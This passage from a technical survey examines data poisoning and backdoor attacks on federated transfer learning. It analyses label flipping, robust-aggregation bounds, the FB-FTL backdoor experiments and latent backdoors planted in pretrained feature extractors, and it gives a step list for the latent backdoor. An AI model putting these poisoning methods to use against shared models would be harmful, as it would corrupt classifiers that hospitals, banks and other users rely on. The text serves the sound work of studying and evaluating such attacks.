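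| Flipped labels | $\Phi_A$ | Score of (0.5, −0.3) | Score of (0.1, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.85, 0.10) | 0.395 | 0.155 |
| First | (0.35, 0.10) | 0.145 | 0.105 |
| First and second | (−0.05, −0.10) | 0.005 | −0.075 |
| First, second and fourth | (−0.55, −0.20) | −0.215 | −0.195 |
| First and fourth | (−0.15, 0.00) | −0.075 | −0.015 |
| Second | (0.45, −0.10) | 0.255 | −0.025 |

An attacker who flips the labels in order needs three flips to turn the first customer into a predicted defaulter. An attacker who picks the first and fourth labels needs only two, because those customers contribute the most to the score, 0.125 and 0.110. Each of the bank's customers contributes $y_i\,(u_i^A \cdot u^B)/4$, and flipping a customer's label subtracts twice that amount from the score.

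The last row is more worrying because one flip reverses the sign of the second entry of $\Phi_A$ and leaves the first entry positive. The model now predicts that the customer at (0.1, 0.7) will default, but it still predicts by a wide margin that the customer at (0.5, −0.3) will repay. An attacker can therefore harm one kind of customer without much effect on the others, as Tolpegin and colleagues did with the dog and cat image classes in the horizontal setting.

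Random errors are much less harmful. If each label flips independently with probability $p$, its expected value is

$$(1-p)\,y_i + p\,(-y_i) = (1-2p)\,y_i$$

so the expected $\Phi_A$ is $(1-2p)$ times the true one. With 10% of labels wrong, the expected score falls from 0.395 to 0.316, and the prediction stays the same. Shrinking the vector does not turn it, so as long as $p$ is below one half, every customer's expected score keeps its sign. With only four customers, bad luck could still reverse a prediction, but with 100,000 the errors nearly average out. A bank that knows only the share of its labels that are wrong therefore knows little about the damage, which depends mostly on whether somebody chose them.

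This calculation holds the networks fixed. In real training, the labels also enter the label loss, which covers only the shared customers whose labels the bank knows. A few false labels therefore weigh far more in that loss than in an average over all the bank's customers. The networks would adapt to the false labels, but the example does not show by how much.

The retailer has no labels to flip, but it can affect the bank's network through the shared customers. When the alignment loss is the negative dot product of the two representations, each training step moves the bank's vector for a shared customer in the direction of the retailer's vector. If the retailer enters a vector ten times as long, its effect on that step is ten times as large. The bank sees only its own gradient, not the retailer's vector. That gradient adds up the effects of all the shared customers, so the bank might notice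 a very crude attack but could not trace it to a record.

### The error that a party without labels cannot measure

The retailer might hope to detect trouble by checking whether its customers resemble the bank's and whether the model fits the bank's labels. A standard theorem explains why both checks can succeed while the predictions are wrong. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, consider a model $h$ that sorts inputs into two classes, and they bound its error in the target domain:

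$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + d(S,T) + \lambda^*$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the model's error in the source domain. The distance $d(S,T)$ measures how differently inputs are distributed in the source and target domains. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of permitted models, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. (This is half of what Ben-David and colleagues call the divergence.) The last term, $\lambda^*$, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single permitted model can achieve.

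The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the model that achieves $\lambda^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most their rate on the source plus $d(S,T)$. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound. If the source error is 5%, the distance 3% and $\lambda^*$ 4%, the target error is at most 12%.

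The firms can estimate the source error from the bank's labelled records. They can estimate the distance without labels, although in a federated setting they would need a private way to do it. They cannot estimate $\lambda^*$ without labels from the target. The theorem applies to the two-party setting if the inputs are the representations that the two networks produce and those networks are already trained and fixed.

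False labels at the bank can cause errors at the retailer while changing only $\lambda^*$ in the bound. Suppose the two firms' customers have identically distributed representations, the same rule determines who repays in both cities, and someone at the bank relabels a recognisable fifth of the customers. A flexible model can fit the false labels perfectly, so the measured source error is zero. The distance is also zero because the inputs have not changed. Yet the model mislabels 20% of the retailer's customers. For those customers, the bank's false labels contradict the retailer's true ones, so any model must be wrong in one domain or the other, which makes $\lambda^*$ at least 20%.

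Labels for the shared customers would normally help to estimate the target error, but here the bank supplies those labels too. If the bank is the attacker, or has an intruder in its systems, the retailer is checking false labels against other false labels. The retailer would need its own evidence, perhaps from a small trial in which it lends money and records who repays.

When $\lambda^*$ is large, low source error and similar inputs no longer guarantee that the model is good. The model may still be good, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on its error.

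### Limits on filtering out bad updates

In the frozen-extractor setting, a server can use robust aggregation to limit the influence of outliers. How well this can work depends on how much the honest clients differ.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) explains that a server should ignore strange updates from attackers and use those from clients with valuable data that nobody else has, but it cannot tell the two apart. ("Byzantine" clients are malicious or faulty ones that may send anything.)

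One theorem sets a floor on the error that any training algorithm can guarantee when some clients are malicious. Let $\delta$ be the share of malicious clients, and let $\zeta^2$ bound the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. For any algorithm, there are clients that satisfy these conditions and leave the final model with an error at least on the order of $\delta\zeta^2/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the honest clients' losses. Doubling the share of attackers doubles this floor, and doubling the differences between honest clients quadruples it. Longer training does not lower it. The result is more discouraging because the clients in the theorem have smooth, bowl-shaped losses with a single lowest point, which are usually easier to minimize than the losses of neural networks.

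Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that a fixed limit such as $\zeta^2$ fails even for ordinary least-squares regression, where the clients' gradients can move arbitrarily far apart as the model gets worse. They allow the disagreement to grow:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\left\|\nabla L_i - \nabla L_H\right\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\left\|\nabla L_H\right\|^2$$

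Here $H$ is the set of honest clients, $L_i$ is the loss of client $i$, and $L_H$ is the average loss of the honest clients. At the best model the gradient of $L_H$ is zero, so $G$ limits the disagreement that remains there, while $B$ limits how quickly disagreement grows elsewhere. With smooth, bowl-shaped losses and $G$ above zero, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee a limited error unless

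$$\delta < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

and that even then the guaranteed error cannot be lower than

$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-(2+B^2)\,\delta}$$

Earlier theory had put the limit on $\delta$ at one half, but it drops to one quarter when $B^2 = 2$. If 20% of clients are malicious, raising $B^2$ from 0 to 2 increases the second fraction in the error bound from 1/3 to 1, which triples the error floor.

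The proof compares two situations that look identical to the server. In both, a small group of clients has its lowest loss at one model, and all the other clients have theirs at a second model. Among those others, a group the same size as the first has losses that rise steeply away from the second model, while the losses of the rest rise slowly. The first group is malicious in one situation, and the group with steep losses is malicious in the other. Because the server receives the same messages in both situations, it has to return the same model, which must be wrong for the honest clients in at least one of them. Allouah and colleagues also show that existing rules can reach the best possible order of error, but they know of no rule that works all the way up to the limit on $\delta$.

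These results give no guarantee for the bank and the retailer. Even if their two networks produced comparable updates, $\delta$ would be one half if one of the two parties were malicious. No algorithm gives a guarantee at that share, however similar the parties are.

One exception is that training can reach the true optimum despite attackers if the honest clients' disagreement disappears there ($G = 0$), as Karimireddy and colleagues prove. This happens when a model has enough adjustable parameters to fit every honest client's data at once, which they consider typical of modern networks. It seems less likely when the extractor is frozen and clients adjust only the last layers. The proof also requires $B^2$ to be below $1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With 10% of clients malicious and $c = 1$, $B^2$ must be below about 0.17, which is a strict condition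 for clients from different domains.

### When the plain average does better

Robust aggregation can also do harm when there is no attacker. Suppose nine honest clients each send a single number, five sending +1 and four sending −1. The average is 0.11, but the median (the middle value, a common robust rule) is +1, which does not reflect the four clients that sent −1.

| Updates received | Mean | Median |
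|---|---|---|
| Nine honest clients | 0.11 | 1 |
| The nine, and one attacker sending −1 | 0 | 0 |
| The nine, and two attackers sending −1 | −0.09 | −1 |
| The nine, and one attacker sending −1,000 | −99.9 | 0 |

One attacker sending −1 moves the mean by 0.11 and the median by 1, though the median happens to end up closer to the honest average. A second attacker sending −1 moves the median to −1, which is 1.11 away from the honest average, while the mean is only 0.20 away. The median holds up better if attackers can send any number, since a single −1,000 moves the mean far from the honest average but leaves the median at 0.

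The server also cannot filter out an attacker who sends −1, because four honest clients send the same value. Karimireddy and colleagues call this a mimic attack. All the malicious clients copy one honest client so that the server gives that client's data too much weight. The researchers also found that the median failed without an attacker when they trained on handwritten digits with some classes rarer than others and unevenly spread among the clients.

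Their remedy is bucketing, in which the server averages the updates in small random groups before applying the robust rule. With the nine honest clients in groups of three, the median of the group averages is always 1/3 or −1/3, much closer to 0.11 than +1 was. But one malicious client contaminates its whole group, and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that groups of size $s$ can multiply the share of malicious inputs by $s$. The paper also shows that bucketing makes the inputs more alike only on average over random draws. An unlucky draw may not help at all, and attackers have their best opportunity in those rounds.

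The choice between the mean and a robust rule therefore depends on how much the attacker can change a client's update. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that in softmax regression, a standard one-layer classifier, clients that follow the protocol exactly but train on false labels cannot send arbitrarily large updates. For a record with features $a$, the gradient for class $k$ is $(p_k - 1)\,a$ if $k$ is the record's label and $p_k\,a$ otherwise, where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$. Changing the label therefore adds $a$ to one class's gradient and subtracts it from another's. The whole gradient changes by $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of $a$, whichever false label the attacker picks.

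This proof fits the frozen-extractor setting more closely than most of the theory does. Clients that train a single classification layer on top of frozen representations are doing softmax regression, with the representation as $a$. The proof also requires the entries of $a$ to be non-negative, which is true of the output of many extractors and easy to arrange for others. But it does not cover clients that send falsified updates directly, or the several local training steps that clients take between uploads in federated averaging.

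Peng and colleagues then compare the error that remains after long training, measured as the squared length of the gradient. This would be zero if training had settled on a model that suited the honest clients. Let $\xi$ be the greatest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, and let $D$ be the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and that average. The remaining error is at most of the order of $\delta^2 D^2$ for the plain mean and $\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule, where $\rho$ measures how far the rule's output can be from the honest average.

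When each honest client has examples of only one class and no two share a class, $D$ is of the same order as $\xi$, because the honest clients differ from one another about as much as the poisoned clients differ from them. The bounds for this case are given below. Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, centred clipping shortens updates that are far from a reference point, and FABA repeatedly discards the update farthest from the average.

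| Rule | Order of remaining error | With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\xi = 1$ | With $\delta = 0.3$ and $\xi = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\,\xi^2$ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | 9 |

The figures leave out constant factors, so the growth from one column to the next is more informative than small differences between rules. FABA's bound becomes infinite when a third of clients are malicious, and the trimmed mean's does when half are. Peng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than order $\delta^2\xi^2$ in this case unless it knows which clients are poisoned, so the plain mean is optimal up to a constant factor among rules without that knowledge.

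The result depends heavily on the clients having very different data. If their data are similar, $\xi$ is small and $D$ is not, and the robust rules have the advantage. In tests by Peng and colleagues with softmax regression, the mean did best when each client had one class and worst when the data were evenly mixed. Clients in federated transfer learning usually fall in between. To use the theorem, a server would have to estimate $\xi$ and $D$, and it can't calculate either without knowing which clients are honest.

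The same problem arises when there is no server and clients exchange models with their neighbours. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* that robust rules then depend on the neighbourhood with the largest poisoned share. Suppose one of ten hospitals has false labels, and a second hospital exchanges models only with that one and one honest hospital. One of the three models the second hospital combines, including its own, is poisoned, although the share in the whole network is 10%. FABA's guarantee no longer holds at one third. The bound for a suitably weighted mean depends only on the share in the whole network, so the mean can do better than robust rules when clients differ enough and have few neighbours.

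False records also do less damage than falsified updates by a measure called stability, which is the most that a model's loss on any example can change when one honest training record changes. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, use it to study how well the model's performance on the honest clients' training data carries over to new data. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses and a robust rule called SMEA, which averages the group of updates that vary least, false records worsen stability by an amount of the order of $\delta/(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the fraction of clients that are malicious. Falsified updates worsen it by at least the order of $\sqrt{\delta/(1-2\delta)}$. If 40% of clients are malicious, these expressions are 0.67 and 1.41.

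Falsified updates can do more harm than false records because a poisoner has to choose its false records before training begins, while a client that writes its own updates can react to what it sees during training. In the proof, the malicious clients watch for the effect of a single changed record and send enormous values once they detect it. However, Boudou and colleagues prove this greater harm only when at least a third of clients are malicious. They have no strong lower bound for smaller shares, which are more plausible in practice, so falsified updates might be no worse than false records in those cases.

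None of these bounds on aggregation rules out a backdoor. They limit a model's loss, or its gradient, on data like the honest clients' own, which does not contain the attacker's trigger. A model could reach the lowest possible loss on every honest client's records and still assign every input with the trigger to the attacker's class. Karimireddy and colleagues leave backdoors as an open problem and study only overall accuracy, so experiments are needed to determine whether a backdoor can get through a frozen extractor.

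## Experiments on poisoning when the feature extractor is frozen

Clients in the frozen-extractor setting can change only the classification layers, so it isn't obvious that a malicious client can plant a backdoor. Arazzi and colleagues tested this in a 2024 preprint and in a revised version published in *Neurocomputing* in 2026. They call their attack FB-FTL (FB for "focused backdoor") and describe it as the first backdoor attack on federated transfer learning. In their tests, ordinary triggers almost always failed, while a trigger made from features that the extractor could already detect usually succeeded. However, they did not report how often the new trigger works on an unpoisoned model, so it is unclear how much of its success came from poisoning.

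### Why ordinary triggers fail

A conventional backdoor links a small patch to the target class, the class the attacker wants the model to predict. If training can change the extractor, part of it can learn to detect the patch. The patch then strongly affects the representation, and the classification layers only have to link that effect to the target class.

A frozen extractor cannot learn a new feature to detect the patch, so it responds to the patch only through features it learned from the public data. Suppose that a photo of a dog has the representation (3.0, 0.5), and that a patch in the corner changes it to (3.0, 0.6). Photos of other dogs have second entries anywhere between 0.2 and 1.0. To classify the patched photo as a cat and the original as a dog, the classification layers would need a boundary between 0.5 and 0.6, which would also cause many ordinary dogs to be classified as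 cats.

The poisoned images therefore act mostly like flipped labels. For the classification layers, they are much like ordinary dog images labelled "cat", so training on them lowers the accuracy on real dogs. Arazzi and colleagues give much the same explanation for why older attacks reduced accuracy in their tests.

This reasoning assumes that the patch barely changes the representation. But a patch that resembles something in the public data can change the representation a great deal, and FB-FTL relies on such patches.

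### How FB-FTL chooses and fills its trigger

Every client has the public images and the pretrained model, and the attacker uses both to prepare the trigger before federated training starts.

The attacker first finds the part of an image that most affects the model's prediction, using GradCam, a tool for explaining image classifiers. The last convolutional layer produces grids of numbers called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some feature appears. GradCam measures how much the score for a class would rise if the values in map $A^k$ were higher, and averages this over the map to get a weight $a_k$. It then combines the maps into a heatmap:

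$$H = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k a_k A^k\right)$$

Suppose two maps have weights of 0.6 and −0.3. At a position where their values are 2 and 1, the heatmap is 0.9. Where their values are 0.5 and 2, the weighted sum is −0.3, so the heatmap is zero. The trigger goes wherever the heatmap exceeds a chosen threshold, which in a photo of a dog is usually on the dog.

The attacker then fills this region with features of the target class. The region starts as random noise, which the attacker adjusts until the altered image, labelled as the target class, would change the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as real images of that class. This method comes from dataset condensation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images that have a similar effect on training. If the target class is "cat", the finished trigger replaces the features that identified the dog with general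 features of cats.

The malicious client trains on ordinary images and on some altered to include a trigger. The trigger's position depends on the image, so the attacker has to alter each new input in a similar way to exploit the finished model. All the image tests altered image files, so they do not show that a sticker on a real road sign would work.

### Results with one malicious client in ten

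Arazzi and colleagues simulated a server and ten clients, one of them malicious. They used half of each dataset's training images as public data and divided the other half among the clients. For CIFAR-10, there were 25,000 public images, and each client had 2,500 private ones. The server trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on the public half, and the clients then trained the classification layers.

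The published paper describes the amount of poison inconsistently. It defines the poisoning rate of 1% as a share of the malicious client's own data, which would be 25 images for CIFAR-10. It also describes the poisoned images as about 1% of the entire training set, which would be 500 images, or 250 if that means only the private half.

The other datasets were CINIC-10, SVHN, and GTSRB. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but is larger, SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and GTSRB contains 43 classes of German traffic signs. For comparison, the researchers ran three attacks with fixed patches, a distributed attack called DBA, and A3FL, which trains its trigger. DBA's main idea is to split its trigger among several malicious clients, which is impossible in a test with only one. The table gives the attack success rates, and its last row gives the calculated rate at which an unpoisoned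 model would predict the target class by mistake.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| Square | 1.0% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Watermark | 2.5% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| DBA | 1.1% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| A3FL | 31.2% | 24.3% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| FB-FTL | 91.1% | 71.1% | 76.6% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary errors | 2.0% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

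Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 model was 81.8% accurate, so it misclassified 18.2% of images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive about 2% of images, so an attack success rate of 2% is not evidence of even a weak backdoor. On the first three datasets, the four older triggers did little or no better than this and seem to have failed almost completely.

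FB-FTL had far higher success rates and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point on every dataset. With two other extractors, VGG16 and ConvNet, its success rates ranged from 61.1% to 93.3%.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

The abstract of the published paper gives an average success rate of 80%, but the four main results average 76.8%. The 80% figure matches the preprint, where three of the ten clients were malicious by default.

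| Main results | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | SVHN | GTSRB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, three malicious clients | 91.1% | 73.3% | 72.1% | 86.5% | 80.8% |
| Published version, one malicious client | 91.1% | 71.1% | 76.6% | 68.5% | 76.8% |

The published version still includes the older figures, in a test of the trigger's position with a stated poisoning rate of 30%. Most of the difference between the averages comes from GTSRB. Traffic signs share many shapes and colours, so the features of one class are less distinctive, and extra malicious clients seem to help the attack more.

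Some of the other published figures may also come from the earlier experiments. All model accuracies that appear in both main tables match to the last digit, and so do A3FL's success rates, even though the number of malicious clients fell from three to one. New training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce them all. If A3FL's rates come from runs with three malicious clients, the comparison probably overstates how well A3FL performs.

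The accuracy losses are also doubtful. According to the table, the square trigger lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.4 points, which would be a surprisingly large drop from 25 false labels among 25,000 private images.

The older triggers succeeded more often in the preprint, at rates between 4.1% and 19.3%. A frozen extractor therefore may not stop them completely when more clients are malicious. These rates are still far below those of FB-FTL.

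### How much the trigger's position matters

To find out why FB-FTL works, Arazzi and colleagues compared three versions. The first put a trigger with target-class features in a corner of the image. The second did the same and covered the most important part of the image with noise. The third, the full attack, put the target-class features over the important part.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | SVHN | GTSRB | Average |
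|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 32.3% | 22.3% | 7.8% | 18.9% | 20.3% |
| Corner, with the important part hidden | 40.0% | 26.7% | 23.4% | 33.3% | 30.9% |
| Full attack | 91.1% | 73.3% | 72.1% | 86.5% | 80.8% |

Hiding the original object raised the success rate by about ten points on average, and moving the new features onto it added another fifty. Position seems to matter, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because the corner patch and the full trigger may also differ in size. Shrinking the trigger by raising the threshold, so that it covered only the hottest part of the heatmap, lowered success rates. Very large triggers did not always help either, possibly because they picked up details of particular example images.

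FB-FTL's full trigger is easy to see. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.135 on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to compare two images and gives lower scores when they look more alike. None of the older triggers scored above 0.006. A modified version that penalises visible changes and starts from the original pixels is much less conspicuous than the full trigger. It scored 0.029, still higher than the older triggers, and had a success rate of 82.2%.

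### Uneven data, text and medical images

Clients rarely have the same mix of classes, so Arazzi and colleagues also divided the images unevenly. A parameter called $\alpha$ controls the division, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes the clients differ more.

| Division of the data | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 91.1% | 71.1% | 76.6% | 68.5% |
| Uneven, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 81.1% | 71.1% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
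| More uneven, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 88.5% | 76.5% | 85.0% | 76.7% |

The published version concludes that uneven data help the attacker, because when few honest clients have images of the target class, the malicious client has more influence over that class and can always make more poisoned images from the public data. The trend from $\alpha = 0.5$ to $\alpha = 0.2$ fits this explanation, but the even division of CIFAR-10 does not, since it gave the highest rate of all. The results at $\alpha = 0.2$ also varied between runs, with standard deviations of about 8 to 13 points. The models became worse too, with accuracy on SVHN falling from 89.2% at $\alpha = 0.5$ to 74.2% at $\alpha = 0.2$, and a weaker model may be easier to attack.

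For text, the researchers replaced GradCam with SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, and swapped the most important words for words associated with the target class. The attack's success rate was 93.4% on CARER (short texts labelled with one of six emotions) and 71.4% on IMDB (positive and negative film reviews).

These figures are hard to interpret. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a short review can make the review negative, and the model would then be right to classify it that way. Arazzi and colleagues say that the new words do not perceptibly alter the text, but they do not report measuring this or checking that readers would still give the original label.

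They also tested three sets of small medical images from MedMNIST, a public benchmark. The success rates were 83.7% for colorectal tissue, 96.7% for retinal scans and 77.1% for kidney cells. The less visible trigger that starts from the original pixels had success rates of 65.0%, 93.3% and 65.2%. The data in these tests was divided evenly among the clients, and the researchers acknowledge that the benchmark does not capture the complexity of real collaborations between hospitals.

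### The missing domain shift

None of these experiments tested transfer between different domains. The public and private images came from the same dataset, so they had the same classes and looked alike. Dividing the private half unevenly changes how common each class is among a client's images, but dogs still look the same in the public and private data. A hospital that adapts a model pretrained on everyday photos faces a much greater difference between the public and private data.

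Arazzi and colleagues concede that their setup is idealised in this respect and leave domain shift for future work. Domain shift could make the attack harder, because the attacker builds the trigger from public images of the target class, and a real public dataset may contain no examples of a rare disease. The attacker might be able to use its own private images instead, but nobody has reported testing this with FB-FTL.

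The attack also requires access to the model's gradients and feature maps. Clients have both when they train on their own devices, but they might not if the extractor ran only on the server or inside protected hardware.

### The missing test on an unpoisoned model

A backdoor is behavior that a model learns from poisoned training data. FB-FTL's trigger might also cause misclassification without poisoning, because it covers the object with features of another class. If the trigger succeeds on a share $a$ of inputs to a poisoned model and on a share $b$ of the same inputs to an unpoisoned one, then poisoning accounts for $a - b$. For CIFAR-10, $a$ is 91.1%, so poisoning would account for about 86 percentage points if $b$ were 5%, but only about 6 if $b$ were 85%.

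Neither the preprint nor the published version reports $b$. The "no attack" row in their main tables gives the model's accuracy but has a dash for the success rate, and the appendices contain no test that measures it. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, since filling it would only require showing the triggered images to a model trained by ten honest clients.

There is reason to suspect that $b$ is high. The attacker tunes the trigger on the public model before any poisoning takes place. The clients start from that same model, and the honest ones train it further on similar images of the same classes. A trigger that already makes the public model classify an image as a cat may well have the same effect on the model the clients produce.

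The amount of poison also had surprisingly little effect. When the researchers increased the number of clients from 10 to 100 but kept only one malicious, the success rate fell by at most five points and stayed above 60% on every dataset. With 100 clients, each would have 250 of the private CIFAR-10 images, so a 1% poisoning rate would mean two or three false images among 25,000. So few images probably did not cause most of the effect. The main published runs used FoolsGold, an aggregation rule that can give an unusual client extra weight, but the preprint mostly used plain averaging and reports the same pattern.

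The attack's persistence also has two possible explanations. In one test, the malicious client took part in the first 10 rounds, and honest clients then trained alone for another 10. The attack's success rate fell by only 5% on average. Arazzi and colleagues conclude that the backdoor can survive after the attacker leaves, because it relies on features in the frozen extractor. But the success rate would also change little if the trigger worked without a backdoor.

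Poisoning seems to matter for the traffic signs in GTSRB, where the attack's success rate rose from about 70% when one in ten clients was malicious to close to 100% when half were. On the other three datasets, changing the share of malicious clients made little difference. FB-FTL most likely combines a deceptive image with a backdoor, in proportions that vary between datasets and that nobody has measured.

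### Deceiving a model that nobody poisoned

Earlier research on transfer learning gives strong reason to expect that an attacker can deceive a model without poisoning it. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) studied companies that download a public model, freeze some of its layers and retrain the rest. The attacker knows the public model and which layers are frozen, but has no access to the retrained layers or the data used to train them.

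The attacker takes an image of a cat and makes small changes to it until its representation at the last frozen layer is close to that of a chosen dog image. Let $T$ be the frozen layers, $g$ the retrained ones, $x'$ the altered cat and $x_t$ the dog. Then

$$T(x') = T(x_t) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(T(x')) = g(T(x_t))$$

for every possible $g$. The retrained layers receive identical inputs, so they must give identical predictions, however much private data went into training them.

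In practice the match is imperfect because the attacker has to keep the changes hard to see, but an approximate match can be enough. Suppose that each class score changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two representations. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most $2L$ times that distance. If $L = 3$, the representations of the altered cat and the real dog are 0.1 apart, and "dog" leads every other class by 1 for the real dog image, then the lead shrinks by at most 0.6, so the model still classifies the altered cat as a dog.

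Wang and colleagues found this weakness in models that recognise faces, irises, traffic signs and flowers. The traffic sign and flower models started from networks pretrained on general photographs, so deception can work despite a real difference between public and private data. FB-FTL's experiments did not include such a difference. Wang and colleagues' models were not federated, but clients in the frozen-extractor setting know as much about the public model as their attacker did.

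Later work reduced what the attacker needs to know. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes an attack that uses only the extractor and requires no knowledge of which classes the finished model predicts. The attack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by over 40%. The attack in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* also requires only the public pretrained model.

*Renofeation* (2020) shows that unfreezing the extractor does not remove the problem, because an attack designed for models with only a retrained last layer can also succeed against models with every layer retrained. Models trained from random starting values were much more robust but often much less accurate, and higher accuracy is the reason to use transfer learning.

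Similar attacks work in federated learning, though the evidence comes from models without frozen layers. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) found that decentralised training, differences between clients' data and averaging all make an input that deceives one model less likely to deceive another. More recent results suggest that these effects offer little protection by themselves. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) considered a client that trains honestly and then uses its own copy of the model to prepare inputs that deceive other clients' models. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

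With no defence, accuracy on the attacked inputs was below 1% in every test on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, while the same models were between 75.6% and 97.8% accurate on ordinary images. Xiong and colleagues also derived a bound suggesting that the attack transfers less well when the attacker and the victim have different mixes of classes, and they measured a moderate correlation in that direction. But accuracy on the attacked inputs stayed below 1% even when the clients' data were uneven, so the difference did not protect the victims in those tests.

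This result does not give the missing value of $b$ for FB-FTL. Xiong and colleagues counted any wrong prediction as a success, while FB-FTL has to produce one chosen class, which is harder. But FB-FTL also changes the image much more, which makes its task easier. Still, an unpoisoned federated model can misclassify almost every deceptive input, so a 91% success rate alone does not show that a model has a backdoor.

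### What freezing prevents

Freezing stops clients from training the extractor to detect a new pattern, as long as the server rejects any changes they send to the frozen layers. The failure of the older triggers supports this, at least for a single malicious client and data from one domain. Clients can still flip labels, because labels directly affect the layers that are still trainable. They can also use patterns that the extractor already detects, whether ordinary features of cats or a trigger that somebody planted before the server froze the extractor.

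Freezing the feature extractor probably makes it easier to deceive the model at prediction time, since every client has an exact copy of the layers that the deceptive input has to pass through. Removing a malicious client and retraining the classification layers would remove a backdoor that the client had planted in those layers, but it would do little against a trigger that already works on a clean model.

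## Experiments on poisoned pretrained models and source domains

An attacker who corrupts the feature extractor before the server adopts it does not need to control a client in the federation, because every honest client builds on the corrupted layers. Researchers first tested this in ordinary transfer learning, where one organisation downloads a public model and adapts it, and began testing it in federated learning in 2023. Other experiments left the extractor clean and poisoned the labelled data used to adapt a model. The attacks often succeeded on more than 90% of inputs, but none of the federated tests described here gave the clients data from different domains.

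### How a corrupted extractor passes on its fault

With a clean extractor, a patch in the corner of a dog photo might change the representation only from (3.0, 0.5) to (3.0, 0.6), as in the earlier example. Someone who controls the extractor's training can make the same patch move the representation to (0.4, 2.8), close to those of cats. Any client whose classification layers recognise cats will then classify the patched dog as a cat, even if all the client's records and labels are correct.

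Let $T'$ be the corrupted extractor, $x$ any image, $e$ the trigger and $r$ an ordinary image of the target class. The attacker trains $T'$ so that

$$T'(x \oplus e) \approx T'(r)$$

where $x \oplus e$ is the image with the trigger added. The clients' own layers then nearly always give both images the same label, as in the attack by Wang and colleagues on clean extractors. Their attacker had to alter each image separately, but here one patch works on every image. Robust aggregation does not help either, because all the clients send honest updates.

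Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, extended the attack to classes that the public model does not have. They call the result a latent backdoor because it has no effect until someone trains the model to recognise the target class. For example, an attacker might want a company's face recognition system to mistake anyone wearing a certain sticker for one particular employee. The backdoor would take effect only after the company trained the model to recognise that employee.

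1. The attacker collects photos of the employee and of other people, and retrains a public model to tell them apart.
2. The attacker computes a small patch that brings other people's representations, at a chosen layer, close to the employee's.
3. The attacker retrains the model so that the patch brings them closer still, while ordinary photos keep their correct labels.
4. The attacker restores the original final layer, which has no class for the employee, and publishes the model with advice on which layers to freeze.

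The company completes the backdoor when it retrains the last layers on data from its own staff. Until then, checking the model's classes one by one cannot reveal the backdoor, because the target is not among them.

In the tests, the patch covered 4% of the image. The attacker had 3 to 50 images of the target class, or only one image in a harder version.

| Pretrained on | Adapted to | Attack success rate | With one target image | Accuracy, corrupted model | Accuracy, clean model |
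|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| German traffic signs | US traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Celebrities' faces | Other people's faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Faces, then the attacker's iris images | Other people's irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Yao and colleagues describe the accuracy of the two versions as comparable, but the corrupted face model was 5.6 percentage points less accurate. A company without a clean copy could not measure this drop. Source and target differed substantially in the traffic sign and iris experiments, so domain shift does not necessarily protect the victim. The attacker did need images from a domain similar to the victim's. For US stop signs, fewer than twenty phone photos taken in the street were enough for a 100% success rate.

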